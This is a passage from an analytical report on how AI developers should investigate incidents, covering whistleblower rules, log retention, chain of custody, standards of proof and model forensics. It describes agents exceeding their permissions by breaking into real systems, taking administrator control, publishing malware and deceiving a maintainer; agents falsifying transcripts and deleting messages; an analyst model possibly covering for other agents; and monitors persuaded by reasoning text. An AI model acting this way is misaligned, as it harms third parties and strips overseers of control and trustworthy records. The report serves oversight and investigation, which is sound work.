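The gaps are serious because developers often use contractors and outside evaluators for safety testing. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53 before passing it, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The harm threshold is also unusually high. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

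SB 53's remedies are stronger. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff. The maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of the law, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* covers one such lawsuit, now under way, in which a former employee says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok.

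The European Union's whistleblower directive is broader. It protects contractors and relatives as well as employees, allows public disclosure in some circumstances, and has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

### Written permission to talk to outsiders

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. The simplest version is a letter that the liaison receives before the first conversation. It should cover:

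- the outsiders' names, including any contractors they hire;
- the subjects the employee may discuss and the information that is off limits;
- the approved channels, and how long the company keeps the messages;
- a person who answers doubtful questions within a day;
- a promise that the company won't dismiss anyone for a good-faith mistake they report promptly.

A letter like this would have made OpenAI decide in August whether Balesni's permission to discuss a proposal with Greenblatt covered Signal, and what Korbak could tell Greenblatt about subjects other than the July logs. If somebody then broke the rules, it would have been much easier to prove.

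Companies also need a default for everyone else. Anthropic's list of excluded information is better for staff than OpenAI's list of approved employees, because staff can check it without asking a manager. But Anthropic's list includes model architectures, and the Astra dispute was about an architecture that might hide a model's reasoning. Somebody has to be able to approve exceptions, and on safety questions that should be the board committee, not the research leaders whose design is at issue.

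The company should also supply the channel. METR and Redwood researchers tested OpenAI's monitoring on devices that OpenAI issued and that never left its premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. If the liaison has a similar device, the company keeps a full record and has less reason to look at the liaison's personal phone. But people are unlikely to criticise a boss on a device the company can read, so private interviews need a separate guarantee.

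### Leak inquiries and dismissals

Leaks can do damage, so developers have to investigate them. The company looking for the source of the Astra leak had recently dealt with an alleged plot to bug its meeting rooms. But a safety inquiry needs people to talk to investigators, and sensible witnesses will keep quiet if the same investigators are also trying to find out who talked to outsiders.

The two inquiries should therefore have separate staff and files. Leak investigators should not see who reported a safety problem, or what witnesses told the safety inquiry, unless the board committee agrees in writing. They should also avoid reading a whole phone, since a lawyer who works for neither side can search it for messages about the leaked subject within fixed dates and pass on only those. Korbak's messages to Greenblatt may well have included frank remarks about OpenAI's failures in July, and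 OpenAI's own security staff asked to see his phone.

Sometimes the same person will be both a whistleblower and a leaker. The company can cut off that person's access the same day, keep them on full pay, and then have someone outside the line of command review any dismissal. Anyone who has reported a safety problem or worked on an investigation in the past year should get the same review. The reviewer, perhaps a retired employment judge who reports to the board committee, would ask which written rule the employee broke, whether they knew about it, how the company treated others who broke it, and whether it would have dismissed them if they had not reported the problem or worked on the investigation.

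A company with good evidence would still win, although managers will object that this makes safety staff impossible to fire. It delays a dismissal by a few weeks, which does little harm. A review that upheld the October dismissals would also have helped OpenAI far more than a statement from its research leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said their policies include a documented procedure for investigating claims of retaliation. OpenAI selected only the option for defined penalties for people who retaliate.

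Some leak inquiries will use AI to search staff messages for suspects. From July 2027, a California employer that relies mainly on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the result, for example with witness interviews. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* adds that the employer can't use a result it fails to corroborate. Developers should follow this rule now, because they know better than most employers how their models make mistakes about people.

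### Anonymous reports and feedback

All four companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question on anonymity accept anonymous reports, though xAI did not specify any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees.

Anonymity often protects reporters less than it seems to. If a report describes a meeting that six people attended, a manager has a one in six chance of guessing who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California doesn't explicitly stop companies from trying to identify internal reporters. A developer's policy should forbid such attempts and make dismissal the penalty. It should also offer a confidential route, where one named person outside research knows who the reporter is and tells nobody. Investigators usually need to ask follow-up questions, and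 an anonymous reporter can answer them only if the channel carries messages both ways.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy had no specific timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving a report. SB 53 now requires large developers to send anyone who reports through the channel a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. Developers must also share the reports and responses with their officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

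Monthly feedback to reporters can help the investigation as well as morale. A reporter who learns that investigators searched one evaluation's logs may know that the problem was in another's. Someone who hears nothing for three months will probably assume that the company has buried the report, and may take it to a journalist.

### Interviews

A lawyer who interviews staff for a company should begin with an Upjohn warning, which tells them that legal privilege over the interview belongs to the company. The company can later give up that privilege and hand an employee's words to a prosecutor. The warning is named after *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Lawyers for the drug company Upjohn had questioned its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the Supreme Court held that the managers' answers were privileged when the US tax authority demanded them.

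Before asking an employee any questions, the company's lawyer warns them that the lawyer represents the company and not the employee, that the conversation is privileged, and that the company alone decides whether to reveal it. The lawyer asks the employee to keep the conversation confidential, but must not suggest that the employee can't report the underlying facts to the authorities. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the contractor KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that threatened discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval.

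The lawyer should record the warning in writing. When lawyers for the chipmaker Broadcom interviewed its finance chief in 2006, their notes did not mention a warning, and a federal judge later doubted that they had given one.

An Upjohn warning can make people say less, but it is worth giving because it avoids misleading them. When engineers rather than lawyers run the interviews, they should still explain who will see the notes and whether discipline could follow.

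The company has to choose between an interview to learn what happened and an interview to decide whether to punish someone. In a disciplinary interview, for example, the best answer for the staff who let the hacking evaluation continue on 27 June would be that they followed normal practice. In a blame-free interview, they might explain that alerts from hacking tests were so common that nobody took them seriously, or that they had no clear authority to stop a run. The company needs that information to prevent another incident.

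Aviation has a working scheme for protecting people who report. US pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The scheme doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

A developer should use blame-free interviews for most incidents in which a model misbehaved, and disciplinary interviews when a report accuses a person of theft, retaliation or deliberately hiding a warning. It has to tell the employee which kind of interview they are in and not switch halfway. If someone in a blame-free interview admits to deleting logs on purpose, the interviewer should stop, and a separate team should start again without the notes from that interview. The developer may lose a confession, but that seems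 worth it, because blame-free interviews will stop working once staff hear about a broken promise.

Employees also need a way to reach investigators without their managers finding out. During the 2024 inquiry into Altman's dismissal, staff had no confidential way to share information with the investigators, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites. Some employees with relevant information may not have come forward as a result.

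Investigators should interview each witness alone, ask open questions before showing any documents, and let the witness correct the notes. They should also put the same questions to several people, including some who probably know nothing. Otherwise a manager who hears the questions may be able to work out who made the report.

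## Preserving evidence and deciding how much proof is enough

Witnesses forget, and some have reasons to distort their answers, so investigators need records to check interviews against. Those records exist only if somebody decided months earlier to keep them. On 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, the first stray file in Artifactory was 91 days old. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have lost its records of how the message board began and of the agents' first unauthorised internet access.

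### What to keep, and for how long

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into faults in the system itself, such as in its training; conditions the agent met, such as a malicious web page; and errors in how the agent understood its task or chose what to do. Different records help investigators examine each kind of cause. The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker hide instructions in an email and make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public notices described the flaw, but to work out why the assistant obeyed, investigators would need the email it read, its prompts and reasoning, its output, and the history of changes to its defences.

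They recommend that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with times, session identifiers and the exact version. Developers should also keep the settings needed to run the model again, a log of the changes in each version, and a record of what each tool did and returned. That record should include how the agent got access to the tool. This would matter in a case like July's, where agents used unsecured credentials they had found.

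Their list is mainly about agents that customers use. An inquiry inside a developer also needs network logs, checkpoints and staff messages. A workable schedule might look like this:

| Record | What it helps to settle | How long to keep it if no case opens | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of internal runs, with reasoning and tool records | What an agent did and what it wrote about it | Two years | A central log team in security |
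| Customer transcripts | Whether a customer broke the rules | 30 days, or two years once a monitor flags them | The same team, opening them only for a case |
| Network, login and weight-access logs | Whether a transcript is accurate, and who could have copied weights | At least 18 months | The same team |
| Checkpoints of models that ran with tools | Whether the behaviour recurs in a rerun | As long as the transcripts | A custodian outside research |
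| Configuration and change logs | What the agent was allowed to do, and what had changed | The model's life plus two years | Engineering, with a copy to the log team |
| Staff messages, alerts and reasons for closing cases | Who knew what, and when | Two years | IT, under rules that compliance sets |

The 18-month figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written with cybersecurity agencies from several other countries. It warns that default log retention periods are often too short, that an organisation can take up to 18 months to discover an incident, and that many systems overwrite old logs when they run out of space. AI developers can also be slow to discover incidents. Anthropic did not find its fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August.

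Saving storage is a poor reason to delete transcripts. A transcript of three million tokens is about 12 megabytes of text, so 1,300 of them would fit on a phone. Checkpoints are expensive to store, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight, and a training run saves many copies. A reasonable compromise would be to keep only the checkpoints that ran as agents with tools. The custodian also needs a list of the checkpoints. OpenAI, for example, had shut down the family of models behind the July attack and locked away the weights by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

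Privacy is a better reason to delete customer data. The 30 days and two years in the table match the periods Ezell and colleagues report for Anthropic. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest that strict conditions for getting such an agreement could at least reduce misuse. The developer could also keep the account, the time and the monitor's verdict without keeping the text.

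Courts can override a deletion schedule. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing copyright claims against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025), the parties later agreed to end the general duty to preserve logs, leave out requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, and preserve new data only for selected accounts. An investigator should start with a similarly narrow order, because preserving every customer's data to study one account is hard to justify.

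When an incident happens inside the company, the order to preserve evidence should be broad. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the July attack on 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They listed eleven categories of material to preserve, including earlier incidents, staff complaints about safeguards and everything relating to the unreleased model, and warned of court sanctions if OpenAI lost any of it. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI promised the officials a technical report. Such a report is useful, but the company chooses which evidence goes into it.

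The letter came two weeks after OpenAI made the connection. The case owner should send a preservation notice on the first day that names the people and systems it covers, and should switch off automatic deletion for them. The developer should move a dangerous model into encrypted storage rather than delete it, because deletion could look like destroying evidence.

### Chain of custody

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. For digital evidence, it starts when someone copies the data and computes the copy's hash, a short string of characters derived from the contents that changes if the contents are altered. They store the hash separately, record the time, source and method, and put the original away. Analysts work on further copies, and anyone can recompute the hash later to confirm that a copy still matches.

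A hash can't show whether someone tampered with a file before the first copy was made, so developers should send records off the machine that produces them straight away. NIST, the US standards institute, advised in its 2006 guide to forensics that systems forward their logs to secure central servers, where an intruder on the original machine can't alter them. This matters more with AI agents, which work fast and, in July, took administrator control of the system that held their own messages. The central store should accept new entries and refuse changes to old ones. Nothing on the research network should hold the store's passwords, and the people who run evaluations should not administer it.

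Agents should not be able to read the evidence store either. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read, and OpenAI says they used it to regain administrator access. Evidence from a hacking incident contains working passwords and attack tools, which an agent with access to the store could use in another attack.

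Containing an incident makes it harder to preserve evidence. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made for themselves. They also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines. These steps were sensible, but each changed systems that investigators might need to examine. One person on the response team should do nothing except copy evidence before colleagues remove it, and log what there was no time to copy.

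### How METR's evidence fell short

METR's investigation is the best published example of what goes wrong when nobody has organised the records for an inquiry in advance. METR received about 80 transcripts at first, then some 200 more, and learned that OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, such as the Hugging Face web address or the vulnerabilities that agents had used. Such a search can easily miss an agent that did something nobody thought to search for.

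On 3 August METR asked for much broader data, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing set because collecting the rest would have taken much longer. To measure the gap, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and identified 15 as being about the Hugging Face attack. It could match only three of those to writers in its transcripts. OpenAI searched harder and matched six. OpenAI also ran a larger test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

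After that, OpenAI invited METR back and supplied 1,196 transcripts. OpenAI had found them with one search for the name of the storage area that held the board, a rule anyone can understand well enough to see what it would leave out. The new transcripts also showed that METR had misunderstood a word that kept appearing on the board. METR had thought it referred to a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one organising much of the work.

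In the larger set, agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what appeared to be tests. Most transcripts also lacked some activity because an agent's container had reset or the record had stopped early. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated these from moments when an agent saw a clock, and tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours out, and the test favoured stretches with many clock readings. The estimates are good enough for a history of the week but not for deciding which of two agents had an idea first. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a single trusted time source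 across all systems, set to UTC, and logs with times to the millisecond if possible. This takes much less work than reconstructing times afterwards.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed, and it thinks significant tampering unlikely. But it had no transcripts from the agents that took over OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, so it could not rule out tampering that day. Nightly copies to a separate store would have let investigators check for tampering by comparing them.

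### What a sample of 100 messages can prove

METR repeated its completeness check on the larger set. It drew 100 random messages from the board, dated 7 to 13 July and leaving out fragments of files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. The agent found the exact action behind 93 messages. METR believes that six more came from agents in its set, and one had no identifiable author. (Its table has seven messages in the middle group, so the rows add up to 101, which makes little difference to the conclusion.)

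The best estimate is that METR's agents wrote 99 per cent of the messages, but a random sample could easily contain just one miss even if the true gap were larger. The usual 95 per cent interval for the missing share runs from almost zero to about 5.4 per cent, or up to 3,400 of the roughly 63,000 messages. METR's conclusion that its agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity is a little stronger than this sample supports alone. If the six probable matches were all wrong, 7 per cent would be missing, and the interval would reach 14 per cent.

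A small sample is more useful for showing that a dataset is missing a lot than for showing that it is nearly complete. METR first found three authors out of 15, which gives an interval of 4 to 48 per cent and was enough to conclude that it had less than half. OpenAI's recount found six, which gives 16 to 68 per cent and left the question open until the test on 300 messages settled it. Showing that very little is missing takes a much larger sample. If investigators trace *n* random messages and find every author, the missing share is probably below 3/*n*, so they would need 300 successes in a row to show that less than 1 per cent is missing, and 3,000 to show less than 0.1 per cent.

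As with audits, a random sample will probably miss rare events. If ten of the 63,000 messages discussed a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff, a sample of 100 would have a 1.6 per cent chance of including any of them, so investigators also have to search for such messages.

Finally, the check could cover only messages still on the main board, so it could not find deleted messages or messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95 per cent of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory, but some agents also shared files through outside services. Because METR sampled messages, it also would not have noticed a missing agent that read the board but wrote nothing.

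### AI models as analysts

At an ordinary reading speed, a transcript of three million tokens takes about 150 hours to read. If that were the average length, one person would need about a century of working time to read METR's 1,300 transcripts. AI also saves significant time on much smaller collections. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its attack log in hours, and estimates that the work would usually have taken days.

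METR had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript in twelve separate sweeps, each time looking for one kind of behaviour and rating what it found from 1 to 5. The results were useful but unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. One sweep missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had founded the message board. METR did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the sweeps. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

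GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, since METR estimates that about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running on it. When METR had a second analysis agent review the misleading account of the malicious code change, the second agent suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR worried that reading so many transcripts of agents helping each other might make the model more likely to side with them.

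METR accepts that its method would fail in the most dangerous case, where the analyst model really is trying to protect other agents. This probably does limited damage to the account of the July incident, because other evidence supports the main story. According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier quotes, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over, matched them against its own platform's logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. It did this with a model from a different developer. The reconstruction corroborates what the agents did, but not what they were thinking. Whether a model's stated reasons can be believed is a separate problem.

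Several safeguards would make AI analysis more trustworthy:

- Use a second model from another developer. Hugging Face advises choosing and vetting one that runs on the company's own machines before any incident, which also keeps stolen credentials in the building.
- Plant transcripts with known answers among the real ones. If the analyst finds 27 out of 30, it is missing about a tenth, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent.
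- Require an exact quotation and its location for every claim, and have an ordinary program check that the quotation exists.
- Give the analyst no network access and no ability to change files, since transcripts can contain text that works on it like an instruction.
- Have people read a random selection of what the analyst flagged and of what it passed over.
- Mark every finding that no person has checked.

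Comparing two analysts' lists can also show roughly how much both have missed. Suppose one finds 40 suspicious transcripts, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second analyst found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60 per cent. If its 30 transcripts are also 60 per cent of all such transcripts, there are about 50 in total. The two have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. This works only if the analysts make independent mistakes. Two copies of one model will tend to miss the same transcripts, which makes the lists overlap more and the search look more complete than it is.

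### A standard of proof for each decision

A standard of proof is how sure investigators must be before they state a finding or the company acts on it. As with pausing a run, the right standard depends on how the harm of acting on a false allegation compares with the harm of ignoring a true one. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly dismissing an employee is four times as bad as wrongly keeping them, it is 80 per cent.

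| Decision | Standard | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | Any report that isn't plainly empty | No minimum |
| Pause a run, or suspend someone's access for a few days | Reasonable suspicion | A few per cent |
| Ban a customer, or change a model's training or safeguards | More likely than not | Over 50 per cent |
| Dismiss an employee, or publicly accuse a person or organisation | Clear and convincing evidence | About 75 per cent or more |
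| Convict someone of a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | 90 per cent or more |

The last three standards come from US law. Courts generally avoid attaching numbers to them, but federal judges in a survey published in 1982 put "clear and convincing" at about 75 per cent on average and "beyond reasonable doubt" at about 90.

Suspicion is enough to justify pausing a run because the company can undo the pause. OpenAI's rule of pausing unless the alarm is false works this way. But the people who want to restart the run should have to show that it is safe.

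Before banning someone, a company should be clear about what it needs to prove. Anthropic could ban the scientists who had disguised their virus research even though it didn't know whether they meant harm, because evading its restrictions already broke the rules. Nor did it have to prove who was using the account, which is often much harder. A company can also try to fix a misbehaving model based on the most likely explanation. If better evidence later points to another cause, the company has wasted some work, but it hasn't wronged anyone.

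Dismissal is harder to undo, so a developer should require clear and convincing evidence before dismissing an employee. The law often requires less, and many US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall* (1998), California's Supreme Court held that an employer that could dismiss a manager only for good cause did not have to prove the misconduct had happened. It needed a reasoned conclusion, based on substantial evidence, after a proper investigation in which the employee could respond. If a dismissed employee had reported a safety problem, SB 53 may require the company to meet the clear and convincing standard in court.

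Only a court applies the criminal standard of proof. Waiting for that much proof before calling the police would be a mistake, since the police can obtain records from other companies that the developer can't. The developer's job is to hand over evidence with an unbroken chain of custody.

A company should require less proof to cut off someone's access than to dismiss them. Some managers will prefer one standard for everything because it is simpler to explain and looks fairer. Suppose the evidence so far suggests a 30 per cent chance that an engineer copied a checkpoint. If the company acts only when guilt is more likely than not, the engineer keeps full access to the weights. If it acts on suspicion alone, it dismisses someone who is probably innocent. With separate standards, it can cut off access the same day and keep paying the engineer while it investigates.

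If there are separate standards of proof, managers may choose whichever one gives the answer they want. The company can prevent this by publishing the table to staff before any case arises and naming the standard used in each decision. To keep a suspension from becoming a dismissal without proof, measures based on suspicion should also expire, perhaps after two weeks, unless the case owner records new evidence.

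### Stating how sure the investigators are

Investigators should report how likely a finding is to be true, and someone else should decide whether that meets the threshold for action. An investigator who knows that dismissal requires a likelihood of 75 per cent may unintentionally round 70 up or 80 down.

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so the company needs a fixed scale. US intelligence agencies have had one since 2015, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. They also judge the quality of the evidence separately from the likelihood. An estimate that an agent was 70 per cent likely to have acted alone is a sound basis for closing the case if the investigator has read every transcript, but not if they have read only three.

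A finding that depends on several steps is less certain than it seems. Suppose a finding of theft depends on four claims: a particular account opened the file, the account's owner was the one using it, the file was a checkpoint, and the copy left the building. If each claim is 90 per cent likely and they are independent, the finding is only about 66 per cent likely. Investigators should give a probability for each step in their report, so that readers can see which one is weakest.

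Claims of "no evidence" need particular care. OpenAI found no evidence that any internal workload had run a software image that agents had substituted for a trusted one. This is reassuring only if its logs would have recorded such a run. It is better to describe the search, as in "We searched the start-up logs of every machine that could have run the image, covering 9 to 20 July, and found no run", and then list any gaps in those logs.

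## Investigating misbehaviour by a model

Logs can show fairly quickly that an agent broke into a stranger's database. It takes longer to decide whether the act was a mistake, a product of the set-up, or a disposition that will recur in other settings, and the remedy depends on the answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, which calls this work "model forensics", gives the example of a model that deletes code written to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make the program run faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would find a way round the filter.

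METR investigates both the character of the behaviour and its root cause. The character includes what the model did, how it reasoned, whether it hid anything and how readily it would do the same again. To establish this, investigators need complete transcripts, including the chain of thought, and must be able to run the model. To find the root cause, they also need the training tasks and rewards, earlier checkpoints, and staff who remember why they made particular choices. In its OpenAI investigation, METR had neither the model nor its training records, so it could not test explanations for the agents' conduct. Anthropic had both when it investigated its own models.

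### Four break-ins and a finding that changed

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests with a hidden flag to retrieve. The prompts incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, and did not say which systems were in scope.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|---|
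| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded the company's user records and, in one run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A document told staff to install a Python package that did not exist | Published malware under that name, then used a security vendor's leaked credentials to enter its database | Simulated |
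| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Scanned nearby addresses and broke into another company's system | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took administrator control of a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise |

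In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be operational failures more than faults in the models, based on what the models had written about being in a simulation. It thought their belief that they were in one was arguably reasonable, but its own post contained evidence against that. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then argued itself out of the worry, partly because the system clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

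When Anthropic withdrew that view six weeks later, it classed both biased reasoning and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm) as misalignment. It also wrote that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic's hurry to disclose seems a good reason for publishing early, but not for being so confident.

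Another inference from July failed. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself, and Anthropic took this as a cautious sign that more advanced models behave better. When researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If each stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have needed about 120 actions to have a 50 per cent chance of stopping. If the chances were linked, it might never have stopped. A transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone, so investigators should be slow to praise or condemn a model for a single decision.

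### Reading the reasoning

Anthropic's researchers put the most trust in the models' chain of thought and answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting these. They read what each model did and the explanation it wrote before each action. Mythos 5 described its results as simulated 72 per cent of the time, did not address whether they were real 27 per cent of the time, and clearly called them real in three cases, about 1 per cent.

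The researchers then showed the same results, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to be evidence of a real system. So the model could recognise the evidence, but mostly failed to do so during its task. This is a good test because it compares the model with itself, but it probably overstates the bias. The original run had been told that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to demand more evidence than a copy that saw one result without that context.

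A written explanation can leave things out, and it can also persuade the reader, as it did the monitor that would have missed the PyPI incident. That monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but about half once researchers removed the chain of thought. Human investigators can be persuaded in the same way, so one of them should read the actions alone and write down a view before seeing the reasoning. Investigators still need both the actions and the reasoning, since the monitor in the research model's case caught the harm only because the model had described it.

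### Questioning the model

Investigators can also cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and record the model's answer. Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 repeatedly whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged in about 88 per cent of its answers that they might. This had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

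Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that nobody operating the test would read its reply (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when asked normally). When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7 per cent.

The wording of a question can produce the finding. In 75 per cent of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that it had permission to enter the real company's system. Researchers then asked who had granted the permission, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. It conceded every time that it had no permission. That question hints that permission was missing, and many models would agree for that reason. Investigators should ask the same question of a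 model that does have permission. If that model also concedes, Opus 4.7's concession proves little.

### Changing the evidence and running it again

Resampling means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with a detail changed. Unlike questioning, it does not rely on the model's account of itself.

The method worked best on Opus 4.7. In reruns of the unedited transcript, the model went on to use the real company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67 per cent), because the model already knew that the company was real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23 per cent, and the remaining use was mostly harmless reading of pages. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. These results suggest that clearly telling the model what it was allowed to do would have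 prevented most of the damage.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When reruns from the point where it chose to publish the package included evidence that the internet was real, the share in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of these reruns, much the same as without the evidence. It stopped using its original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

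Researchers also reminded the model to touch only the systems named in its task. It stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. In July Anthropic had thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet altogether. That view looks right for Opus 4.7 but doubtful for Mythos 5, whose runs lasted hundreds of turns.

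Resampling has weaknesses. An edited transcript can look artificial, and another AI model has to make up the responses of websites and tools. The rerun also starts with the earlier misconduct in the transcript, so the model may just be continuing that behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used resampling on an incident of its own. In July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. A misconfigured network could not be the explanation here because, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off.

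When a run grows too long for a model to take in at once, its software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary the model was working from, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, with a simulator in place of the internet.

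After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements (the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing). When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in conditions where they said, if asked, that this would cause real harm. This result also depended on the wording of the question. When the models were asked simply whether the maintainer was real, only three still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

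These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where a flat statement did stop Mythos 5. The most likely reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the latest result the model read, while the institute put its statements in a summary of past work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that instructions about scope would normally come in the prompt instead. Together, the experiments suggest that Mythos 5 obeys a limit it has just read but gradually gets around an older one.

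Investigators should also read the summaries, because the model will later treat any wrong guess in them as fact. In the UK case, the original summary described the maintainer as a "persona", and the researchers had to replace such words with neutral ones before they could test anything.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common one from Mythos 5, which appeared in 90 per cent of its answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have one too. All the bad arguments supported carrying on. Random errors would have pointed both ways, so the researchers concluded that the model was using motivated reasoning. But they built the catalogue from errors they had noticed, and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easier to overlook.

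### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Anthropic used one tool that turns activations into a paragraph of plain English and another that scores how closely an activation resembles the one that usually precedes a given word. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19 per cent) the first tool produced a description like "this is real". The model called its actions harmless in 2,430 answers, and in 103 of these the first tool repeatedly produced descriptions of it as rationalising.

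The tool can make things up, so its output does not prove that the model lied. Even an accurate description may be innocent, because a model writing an argument for continuing is "building a justification". The 19 per cent figure would be more informative if compared with how often the tool reports "real" in exercises that were simulated. Anthropic called the results inconclusive on their own, and a company should use them only to support a finding that rests mainly on other evidence.

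### Rebuilding the incident

Replaying a few transcripts cannot show how a model usually behaves, so Anthropic had an AI auditor build new hacking exercises on a simulated internet. The only solution to each exercise lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into somebody else's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82 per cent of its 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

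Anthropic attached several warnings to these figures. The auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often models meet impossible tasks like these in normal use. Every model that did severe harm had also written, correctly, that the environment, or at least the people in it, was fake.

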